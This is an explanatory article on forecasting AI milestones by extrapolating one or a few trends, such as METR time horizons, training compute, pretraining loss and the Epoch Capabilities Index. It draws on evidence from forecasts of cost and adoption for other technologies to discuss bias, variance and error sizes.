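# Forecasting AI milestones from one or a few trends: how it is done and how reliable it is

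## What a few-variable forecast is

A few-variable forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) extends the past trend of one or a few measured quantities to find the date when the trend would reach a chosen level. Forecasters leave out everything else on the view that each added variable brings more guesswork. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, summarizes the method as picking an indicator, estimating how fast it changes and solving for the date when it crosses a threshold. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, call the same practice trend extrapolation.

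The best-known recent example is from METR, which tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the best models could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continues, it will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work, in 2030, a date that METR (2026) repeated in a note on the method's limits. Growth has since been faster than this trend, so the date is outdated, but the reasoning is typical. The variable is task length, the *threshold* is 167 hours, and the *milestone*, the event in the world that people want to date, is AI carrying out a month-long software project.

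Anyone who dates a milestone in this way makes three claims at once:

1. The trend will continue until the variable reaches the threshold.
2. The threshold sits at the right level: 167 hours, say, and not 20 or 2,000.
3. Reaching the threshold brings the milestone about, and nothing that the variable leaves out stands in the way.

Past data provide direct evidence about the trend, much less about where to set the threshold, and almost none about whether the milestone will follow once the trend reaches it.

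Governments use such forecasts to decide when to prepare for more capable AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions once AI completes multiweek software projects on its own. Safety researchers use the forecasts to choose projects, because a five-year deadline rules out work that a fifty-year one would allow, as CeSIA's textbook chapter *Forecasting* points out.

### Growth on a logarithmic scale

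A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* each year, so a doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year. Small changes in doubling time make a large difference to yearly growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a factor of ten, or one *order of magnitude*, a year. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, a tenfold gain took nearly two years.

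On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks nearly flat and then rises steeply, so it is hard to judge by eye where it is going. A *logarithmic scale* gives equal distances to equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and a forecaster can extend it with a ruler. The scale can also make large errors look small. On a graph that covers five orders of magnitude, an error of a factor of two is easy to overlook, but it moves the forecast date by a whole doubling time.

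### The crossing date

The ruler is not really necessary, because the date follows from one formula:

t* = t0 + (log threshold − log present level) / growth rate

Here t0 is today's date, or the date of the present level if that differs, and the growth rate is in log units per year. Any logarithm base works if it is the same throughout.

In an invented example, a quantity stands at 10 on 1 January 2027 and doubles every six months, and the threshold is 160. Each doubling adds 0.301 to the quantity's base-10 logarithm, so the logarithm grows by 0.602 a year. To reach the threshold, it must rise by 1.204, from 1 to 2.204. Dividing 1.204 by 0.602 gives two years, so the line crosses the threshold on 1 January 2029. Counting doublings is a quicker way to get the same answer, since 160 is 10 doubled four times, and four doublings at six months each take two years.

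The formula shows how errors in the inputs change the forecast date. If the threshold should have been 1,600, the crossing comes 3.3 doublings later, or about 20 months, and the delay would be the same if the original threshold had been a century away. An error in the growth rate multiplies the whole wait. If the quantity doubles every twelve months, the two years become four, and a forecast of twenty years would have become forty. Forecasts of distant milestones therefore depend mostly on the growth rate, while for near ones the choice of threshold can matter as much.

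Faster growth also reduces how far a misplaced threshold shifts the forecast date. A tenfold error shifts it by nearly two years when the doubling time is seven months, and by one year when it is 3.6 months. Errors in the estimate of the present level shift the date in the same way. METR estimates that its measurements of individual models have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for recent models. A forecast that starts from one model's score may therefore be a doubling time early or late because of that uncertainty alone.

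### The quantities forecasters measure

Some variables describe what goes into an AI model and others describe what comes out. The main input is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. According to figures collected by Sarma and colleagues, the training compute of leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling about every four and a half to six months. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so *effective compute* multiplies training compute by the gain from better algorithms. For example, if training compute grew fourfold in a year and new algorithms needed only a third of the operations to reach the same capability, effective compute would grow twelvefold.

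*Pretraining loss* lies between input and output. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. It produces a base model. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average, over text the model has not seen, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right word one chance in eight has a loss of 3 in base 2, because 8 is two to the third power. A lower loss is better. Forecasters like loss because it follows scaling laws, in which each doubling of compute or data lowers it by about the same fraction. But as Sarma and colleagues observe, the link between loss and general intelligence is unclear, so this regular fall does not by itself establish what level of loss would mark a milestone.

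The basic measure of output is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Percentage scores are poor variables for long forecasts because they cannot exceed 100. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, models went from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024, close to the human expert score of about 90. That leaves little room for the score to keep rising, however much the models improve.

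The *time horizon* avoids the ceiling by using a length of time instead of a score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first records how long skilled people take to do the tasks. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less. The 50% applies to tasks of that length as a group, and the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

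A *capability index* instead combines many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts tests on a common scale, so that easy tests can separate weak models and hard tests can separate strong ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a score of this kind. Unlike hours, its units have no everyday meaning, but the index draws on far more tests than any single benchmark can.

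### How each claim can fail alone

The trend may change even if the other two claims hold. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits the growth of time horizons into a part due to base models and a part due to reasoning training, and fits an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. The fit suggested a plateau in the near future unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. METR's reply to such fits is that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The measurements of November 2026 favour METR's view, since they showed that growth had sped up. But the speed-up was also a departure from the original trend, and a forecaster who trusted the seven-month line would have expected progress later than it came.

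A trend can also change because the test used to measure it changed. When METR replaced its first set of tasks with a second, Costa compared seven models tested on both. Two models one doubling apart on the old tasks were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new ones (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven models, but it suggests that changing the test added about a fifth to the measured growth in doublings, which matters for any forecast that extends the trend.

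The threshold is easier to get wrong, because there is seldom a past case to check it against. The sceptical essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* attributes to METR the suggestion that AI might substantially automate AI research once its horizon reached tens of hours. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, but whether they have met the milestone depends on what "substantially automate" means. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI. That is a large effect, but a reader who took the phrase to mean that machines do nearly all the work would put the threshold higher.

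The threshold also depends on the success rate built into the variable. Epoch AI gave the example of a model with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent success. Its horizon was about 15 minutes at 80 percent, and extending the fitted curve to 99 percent gave less than a minute. Going from 50 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of success by four and divides the horizon by four, so odds of 99 to 1 should divide it by about a hundred. METR warns that existing tests cannot measure a 99 percent horizon, so this extrapolation deserves little trust. But if a job needs such reliability, a forecast from the 50 percent horizon is too early by some six or seven doublings, which is almost four years at the old pace.

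The variable can also reach a well-chosen level on schedule without much happening. Chess is the standard example. Epoch AI recounts that a similar analysis of chess, using a speculative conversion from playing strength to hours, would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or even days. Some researchers at the time regarded chess as a good stand-in for general intelligence. Epoch AI's other example is email. Most messages take a person well under an hour, and models with a one-hour horizon could write good ones, but people kept writing their own, largely because the models lacked information about what they had agreed last week or whether they wanted the job on offer.

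It can be hard to tell whether a threshold is misplaced or the variable does not track the milestone. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that ratio held steady, forecasters could correct for it by raising the threshold about fortyfold, which would delay the predicted date by a little over five doublings. Naam holds that the gap is widening. If so, no fixed threshold will work, because the variable and the work it is supposed to represent are growing at different rates.

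### Forecasting the variable and forecasting an event

A forecast of the variable itself avoids these problems with thresholds and milestones. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and extended this trend for three years to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. Their index behaves like a logarithm, so one can add the yearly gain directly. The forecast requires only that the trend continue, and anyone can check it when the date arrives. They note that 0.55 units is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The forecast doesn't cover what a model three such gaps further on could do in an office or a laboratory.

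Most people who consult forecasts want an answer to that separate question. Lifland and colleagues forecast an event, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", and expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than keep a team of the world's best humans without AI. No instrument measures this directly, so a forecaster working from a trend has to choose a threshold and defend the claim that crossing it is enough for the event to occur.

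A forecast must also specify which stage of the event it dates. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in ordinary products and from its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no great change in employment before 2045 may therefore both be right. The intervals between these stages vary widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A trend in capability scores can be used to date at most the first appearance of an ability. A forecaster also needs evidence about adoption to date its effect on wages or output.

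## Why technology forecasters keep to few variables

Forecasters who keep to few variables may leave out what they know about adoption, production volumes or research budgets. This looks wasteful. They usually defend it by saying that each added variable makes the forecast more volatile, but they use "volatile" in two different senses.

### Noisy series and unstable forecasts

A series is noisy when its yearly changes vary a lot. The price of a solar panel, for example, may fall by a quarter one year and rise slightly the next. This noise comes from the technology and its market, and no forecasting method removes it.

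A forecast is unstable when its answer moves a long way with each new data point, say from 2031 to 2036 and back to 2030 within a year. Noise makes a forecast less stable, and so does estimating more parameters from the same data (a starting level, a growth rate, how fast that rate changes), because each new point can then move the answer further.

An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a forecaster has ten yearly measurements on a logarithmic scale, the last of which is 10 percent too high, and extends them five years with an ordinary least-squares fit. The error raises the forecast by 6 percent for a straight line, which has two parameters, and by 27 percent for a quadratic, which has three. For a cubic, which has four, it more than doubles the forecast. Ten points contain little information about curvature, so a small error at the end can bend the curve noticeably,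 and five years of extrapolation magnify the bend.

If growth is speeding up or slowing down, a straight line will be wrong in the same direction every time. Statisticians call this error *bias*, and they call the error that comes from estimating parameters from noisy data *variance*. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and the noise in the future data. In the example, if each measurement is typically off by 10 percent, the line has a smaller error on average than the quadratic, despite having the wrong shape, unless the growth rate changes by more than about 0.9 percentage points every year and keeps changing at that pace through the forecast period.

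Trend lines also leave out causes that have not yet affected the data. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough economic reason to build anything faster. An engineer and an economist might have foreseen this, but a curve fitted to the earlier records would have predicted still higher speeds.

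### Tests on other technologies

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from the costs of industrial products. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It used a *backtest*, which means fitting each formula to the data available in a past year, forecasting the later costs and measuring the error.

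Two of the formulas have a single explanatory variable and a long history. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

Moore: cost = B · e^(−at)

Wright: cost = C · x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is cumulative production (everything produced so far), and the other letters are constants to estimate. Another formula used annual production, and another used cumulative production with a one-year lag. The remaining two each had two variables, cumulative production and either annual production or time.

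Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The formula that combined production with time fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The formula that used both annual and cumulative production was less accurate than the others at long horizons, and they attribute this to its extra parameter. Both are cases of *overfitting*, in which a formula is flexible enough to match random variation in past data. The choice among the remaining formulas mattered little. Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

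Including production improves little on a forecast based on time alone, even though production should drive learning, because cumulative production itself grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls at rate a and cumulative production grows at rate g, then cost is inversely proportional to production raised to the power a/g. Wright's law, which relates cost to production, then gives the same forecast as Moore's law, which relates cost to time. Suppose that cost falls by 0.10 a year in natural-log units and production doubles every three years. Each doubling then cuts the cost by 26 percent, the same as three years of the time trend. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If production began to double every two years, the fall in cost would speed up to 0.15 a year under Wright's law and stay at 0.10 under Moore's.

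*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison and again found Wright's law only slightly ahead. When one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. That is good evidence for leaving production out of a forecast while production grows steadily, but Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of unsteady growth to tell whether the same holds when growth stops being steady. A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to forecast production, which adds an error that a backtest with known production figures leaves out.

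### How far off a trend forecast is likely to be

A small number of parameters has a further advantage: the forecaster can work out the likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it moves by a constant slope μ plus a random shock:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

The shocks have mean zero and standard deviation K, which measures how noisy the series is. They also accumulate, so after a bad year the technology continues from its worse level instead of returning to the earlier trend line.

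The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes. That average has variance K²/m, because averaging m independent shocks divides their variance by m. Extending it τ years multiplies the slope error by τ and its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Over the same τ years, new shocks arrive and add τK². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

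The first term is future noise, which no amount of past data can reduce. The second comes from not knowing the true slope, and it becomes larger than the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the past data.

With ten years of data, the bracket equals 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead and 20 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is K times the square root of the bracket, or 2.7K at five years and 4.5K at ten. Dividing by the slope, as in the formula for the crossing date, converts the error to years. The table shows the results for two technologies, using the slopes and noise that Farmer and Lafond measured.

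| | Solar modules | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in log cost | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Yearly noise, K | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Typical error in cost, 5 years ahead | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.9 |
| The same error in years | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Typical error in cost, 10 years ahead | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.9 |
| The same error in years | 6.7 | 2.1 |

The transistor series is the noisier of the two, and its cost is harder to forecast. Forecasts of its milestone dates are still much more accurate, because its trend is fast enough that a bad year delays a milestone only briefly. The accuracy of a forecast date depends on the ratio of the noise to the trend's slope.

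Real forecasts have larger errors than the table shows. In the backtest, squared errors were about twice what the basic formula gives. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to successive shocks tending to go in the same direction. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few years, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 9/7 for ten years of data. With both corrections, the solar errors grow to about six and ten years, and the transistor errors to about two and three. A forecast date ten years away is of little use if the error is also ten years, but the forecast can still indicate direction. For example, using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 percent.

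The backtest behind these corrections covered 53 technologies and more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies. They shrank when forecasts used a longer record, up to 16 years of past changes, as expected if slopes are fairly stable. For forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, there was some sign that progress was slower than predicted.

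The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster who had only the early part of one of those records would not have known to exclude that technology.

In treating the linked shocks, they accepted bias to reduce variance. The strength of the link probably differs from one technology to another, but estimates from such short series were unreliable, ranging from one extreme to the other. So they used a single value for all 53 technologies. That value is probably wrong for most of them individually, but it matched the observed errors well.

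### Adoption and the unknown ceiling

Costs can fall for decades without an obvious floor. The number of people who own a television cannot rise for ever, so a forecast of adoption needs at least one more parameter, for the ceiling. The standard model is that of Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, who tested it on eleven products. In the notation of the technical note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, *The Bass Model*, slightly simplified, it is:

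new buyers per year = (p + q · N/M) · (M − N)

N is the number of people who have bought so far, and M is the ceiling, the total number who will ever buy. The coefficient p is the tendency to buy regardless of what others do, and q is the strength of imitation, which matters more as the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, N/M, rises. Imitation makes sales grow early on, but they later fall as the pool of remaining buyers, M − N, shrinks.

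Lilien and colleagues give the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a ceiling, M, of 16 million. Sales start at p times M, or 1.6 million a year. They peak at 2.5 million a year after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or about 2.8, when 38 percent of the eventual buyers own one.

The difficulty appears when one multiplies out the equation:

new buyers per year = pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

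Early data show the starting sales and the initial growth, which determine the first two terms. Separating M from p and q also requires the last term, which is tiny while N is small because it depends on the square of N. At 5 percent adoption in the example, the last term is about 1 percent of sales, well within ordinary noise. The ceiling can be measured only once growth has visibly begun to slow.

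Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, measured the consequences on twelve innovations. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already bought. As the observed number of buyers rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent, q fell by 10 percent and p rose by 15 percent. The estimates drifted in the same way on data simulated from the Bass model itself, so a wrong model cannot be the whole explanation. In realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low. For six innovations, they added free parameters to try to correct the fits, but this made the drift worse.

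*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* compared the Bass model with a more flexible model that includes it as a special case. On data simulated from the flexible model, the flexible model forecast more accurately at every horizon. On twelve real data sets, it was more accurate one step ahead, but its forecasts deteriorated faster than the Bass model's at two and three steps. Extra flexibility can thus improve next year's forecast while reducing accuracy at the longer horizons that milestone forecasts usually need.

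In 1966, Bass famously used three years of sales figures to forecast that sales of colour televisions would peak in 1968 at 6.7 million. They did peak that year, at a slightly lower figure, while the industry had built capacity for 14 million picture tubes. Three observations are just enough to fix the model's three parameters, so Bass had no data left to check the fit. Krishnan, Feng and Jain (2023) retell the story in *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales*, and their results suggest that he was fortunate. They predicted when sales of 18 later products would peak, using 130 sets of data that stopped at or before the peak. Other things equal, doubling the number of data points roughly halved the error in the predicted date.

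Their review of earlier work mostly favours small models. For example, models with two or three parameters forecast the adoption of telephone systems better than those with four. A clear exception is a version of the Bass model with added explanatory variables such as price and advertising, which gave better forecasts one step ahead. However, a firm knows its own prices and advertising in advance because it sets them, while a technology forecaster seldom knows the future values of the causes they would like to add. When the sales series is short, Lilien and colleagues recommend fitting only p and q and fixing the ceiling from other evidence, such as a survey of buying intentions. They also warn that past cases come mostly from products that succeeded.

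### Solar forecasts and premature ceilings

Ceilings do as much harm when forecasters set them by judgement. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects the growth of solar power in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Edition after edition showed yearly installations levelling off at about their current rate, but they kept growing. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes this using a chart by A. E. Hoekstra and compares it with United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly showed rates levelling off in countries where they kept falling. The IEA presents its main projections as consequences of current policy, not as predictions, which excuses some of the error, but many readers took them as forecasts.

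For example, Farmer and Lafond compare an IEA scenario meant to be favourable to renewables with a plain extrapolation of solar growth. The IEA scenario had solar panels producing 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050. The extrapolation had solar reaching 20 percent of all energy use, not just electricity, by 2027.

The extrapolation will also turn out badly wrong. Solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than cost does, and they attached no error estimate to that forecast. The solar record shows the risk of forecasting a slowdown without evidence of when it will start, a risk that also applies to S-curves fitted to AI data, but it doesn't show that extending a trend is reliable in general.

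### Simple and complex methods in general

Forecasters in business and economics have compared simple and complex methods for much longer. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. None of the papers showed, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy. In the 25 papers with usable numbers, complexity raised the error by 27 percent on average.

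This result supports few-variable forecasts less than it seems to. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, and they say that the number of variables does not matter. The index method, one of the methods they favour for elections, uses many causal variables. It examines each one separately and then combines them, and it beat regressions that estimate all the weights at once from the data. This fits the argument about parameters, since many variables do little harm if the forecaster doesn't estimate a weight for each from a short record. Green and Armstrong also decided for themselves which methods counted as complex, and critics could classify them differently.

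Technology forecasters are right that judging a model by its fit is risky. In one experiment they cite, researchers built 50 economic models from randomly chosen variables, and the models fitted about as well as established published ones.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the M competitions, in which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues give many teams the same data series and score their forecasts against data held back. Simple methods did well in the first competition, published in 1982. The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 series, and the winning entry combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a classic method that gives recent data more weight. Its error was about 10 percent lower than that of the organizers' benchmark, a simple average of three smoothing methods. Entries that used machine learning alone did worse than the benchmark.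 In M5, in 2020, teams forecast sales at Walmart stores 28 days ahead, and machine learning clearly outperformed simpler methods. The winner, which used large numbers of decision trees, beat the best benchmark by more than 20 percent.

These winners had far more parameters than any trend line, but they were trained on thousands of series at once instead of one short series, so a pattern in one product's sales helped to forecast another's. Added complexity improves forecasts when there are enough similar cases to learn from. For technology trends, it is less clear whether it helps. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched nearly 5,500 records and found only 25 studies that extrapolated a technology's performance and checked the result on held-out data. They concluded that more evidence is needed to tell whether newer hybrid methods beat the traditional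 ones.

### What is different about AI

AI forecasters are closer to the solar analyst than to the Walmart teams, and in some ways worse off than either. METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019, which gives about seven yearly changes. Testing more models each year reduces measurement error but does not lengthen the record, because in a random walk the estimated slope depends only on the first and last points and the time between them. Forecasters would have to estimate a ceiling, a bend or a second cause from the same seven years of data, so elaborate models of AI progress take many of their parameters from judgement.

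The measures of progress also change. A kilowatt-hour is the same unit in every decade, but Farmer and Lafond still worried about products such as televisions, whose quality rose while the statistics counted only the number of sets. AI tests stop being useful within a few years. Costa's comparison of METR's two task sets suggested that replacing a test can by itself alter the measured growth, so a backtest across the change would mix progress in AI with changes in the tests.

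Comparable cases are scarce as well. Farmer and Lafond could estimate the typical size of forecast errors from 53 technologies with largely separate histories. AI has dozens of benchmarks, but they measure the same models, built with the same chips and methods, and their scores tend to rise together. Applying the error estimates from other technologies to AI requires assuming that AI behaves like them, yet it is improving faster than any of the 53. DNA sequencing improved fastest in that group, with its cost falling by 0.84 a year in log units. AI time horizons grew by about 1.2 a year even at the old doubling time of seven months, and by 2.3 at the recent one.

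The borrowed figure is still a useful rough guide. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had noisier trends, with K averaging about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the slope. If that held for time horizons at the older pace, a five-year forecast from seven years of data would typically be off by a little over two years under the basic formula, and by about three and a half years after both corrections.

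## Choosing the variable to follow

A forecaster who follows only one or two variables has to choose them well, because the rest of the forecast can't correct for a poor choice. Each variable needs a long, steady record, since more years of data give a better estimate of its slope. It should have no built-in ceiling below the threshold. Its definition must stay the same, or the trend will mix progress in AI with changes in measurement. It should be hard for developers to improve the number without improving the capability it represents. The variable also needs a known link to the milestone, because without one, even an accurate forecast of the variable can't be used to date the milestone.

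No variable in use has all five properties. Quantities from early in a model's development tend to be more clearly defined, but they are less closely related to the model's abilities than quantities from the end.

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Single benchmark | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Since 2010, partly from outside estimates | Since 2022 at OpenAI | Usually a few years | Since 2022 | Since 2019 |
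| Ceiling | Only money and hardware | A floor at an unknown level | 100 percent | None while harder tests keep coming | None while longer tasks keep coming |
| Definition | Stable | Depends on the text and how the model splits it | Stable | Changes a little as tests join | Changed with METR's task set |
| Gaming | Hard to fake, easy to bypass | Easy to make look worse | Easy to train for | Harder, because it uses many tests | Developers can train on similar tasks |
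| Link to milestones | Weak and weakening | New abilities follow, but nobody knows which | Narrow | Indirect, through other measures | Closest, in hours of work |

### Training compute

Training compute appeals to forecasters and lawmakers because it is counted in arithmetic operations, which are the same now as they were in 2010. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, the most capable of their time. But compute is a useful measure only while more of it means more capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws assumed AI would improve through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

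Better algorithms have weakened the link further. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that they now account for most of the growth in capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the figure, so a compute series that includes outside estimates for Anthropic's models may be too high.

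Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. Computing power would still matter a great deal, since companies also use it for experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training. But operations per training run would no longer be a good guide to which models are best. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, but its accuracy depends on how well we can estimate the gains from them.

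### Why single benchmarks saturate, and how the ECI joins them

A benchmark measures what models can do, but only over a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, describes this with a simple equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α is larger when the questions are about equally hard, because a model then goes from failing most of them to passing most with a small increase in capability.

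On a hypothetical test with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, GPT-4o, whose estimated capability is 1.77, should score about 33 percent, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 88 percent. Both would score above 99 percent if the difficulty were 0, and below 1 percent if it were 4.5. The difference in capability is the same in all three cases, but only scores on the first test would reveal it.

The same equation can be used to estimate how long a test stays useful. A score rises from 10 to 90 percent as capability increases by 4.4/α, or about 1.5 units when the slope α is 3. At the pace of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured, the best models make that gain in under three years. After that, scores stay nearly flat because the test has no harder questions left, so the flat scores are not evidence that capability has stopped rising.

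To get a longer record, Ho and colleagues estimated C for every model and D and α for every benchmark at once, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method relies on models having benchmarks in common. An old model and a new one may share none, but they can still be compared if a third model has scores on a benchmark from each. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

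Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale for capability and difficulty, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. To set the scale, Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else relative to it. Epoch AI rescales the results for its published index, the ECI, so GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 in the paper, while leading models of late 2025 score around 150 on the ECI.

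The fit uses no dates or compute figures, yet the capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line over time. This is good evidence that the index has the steady record a forecaster needs. The index is also more closely linked to practical work than most single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used about 60 percent of the models with known time horizons to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85 percent of the variation, against a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google is a reason for caution about this link, because horizons inferred from the ECI were more than thirty times too long.

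A single index score also hides differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than expected from their index scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. If developers all shifted their effort towards coding, the index could rise without matching progress towards a milestone that depends on vision.

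The index's estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, which cover the tasks whose dates forecasters most want to predict. Almost every model scores near zero on these benchmarks, where the curve is flat, so the scores barely constrain the fit, and it probably overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty.

### Pachocki's case for loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers a measure from earlier in the process, how well a model compresses text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Predicting text and compressing it are the same task. In base 2, the loss is the average number of bits the model needs to store each word, so better predictions make shorter files. Pachocki argues that training a very good compressor produces the intelligence and most other techniques only harness it, so the pace of progress in compression should be the best guide to the pace of AI.

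Loss also has practical advantages. It sums up broad ability in one number, it has not saturated as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin. OpenAI's record covers 13 models, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's code, which they had not seen. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the levels that Pachocki associates with new abilities. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Large gains in computer security and mathematics came below 0.8. After OpenAI's researchers moved to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

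Pachocki expects further abilities of this importance between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The main weakness of loss as a forecasting variable is that forecasters can estimate when it will reach 0.70 but not which milestone will come with it. Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after the abilities had appeared. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) had similarly concluded from smaller models that some abilities appear only at lower loss, so forecasters cannot predict them all from models with higher loss.

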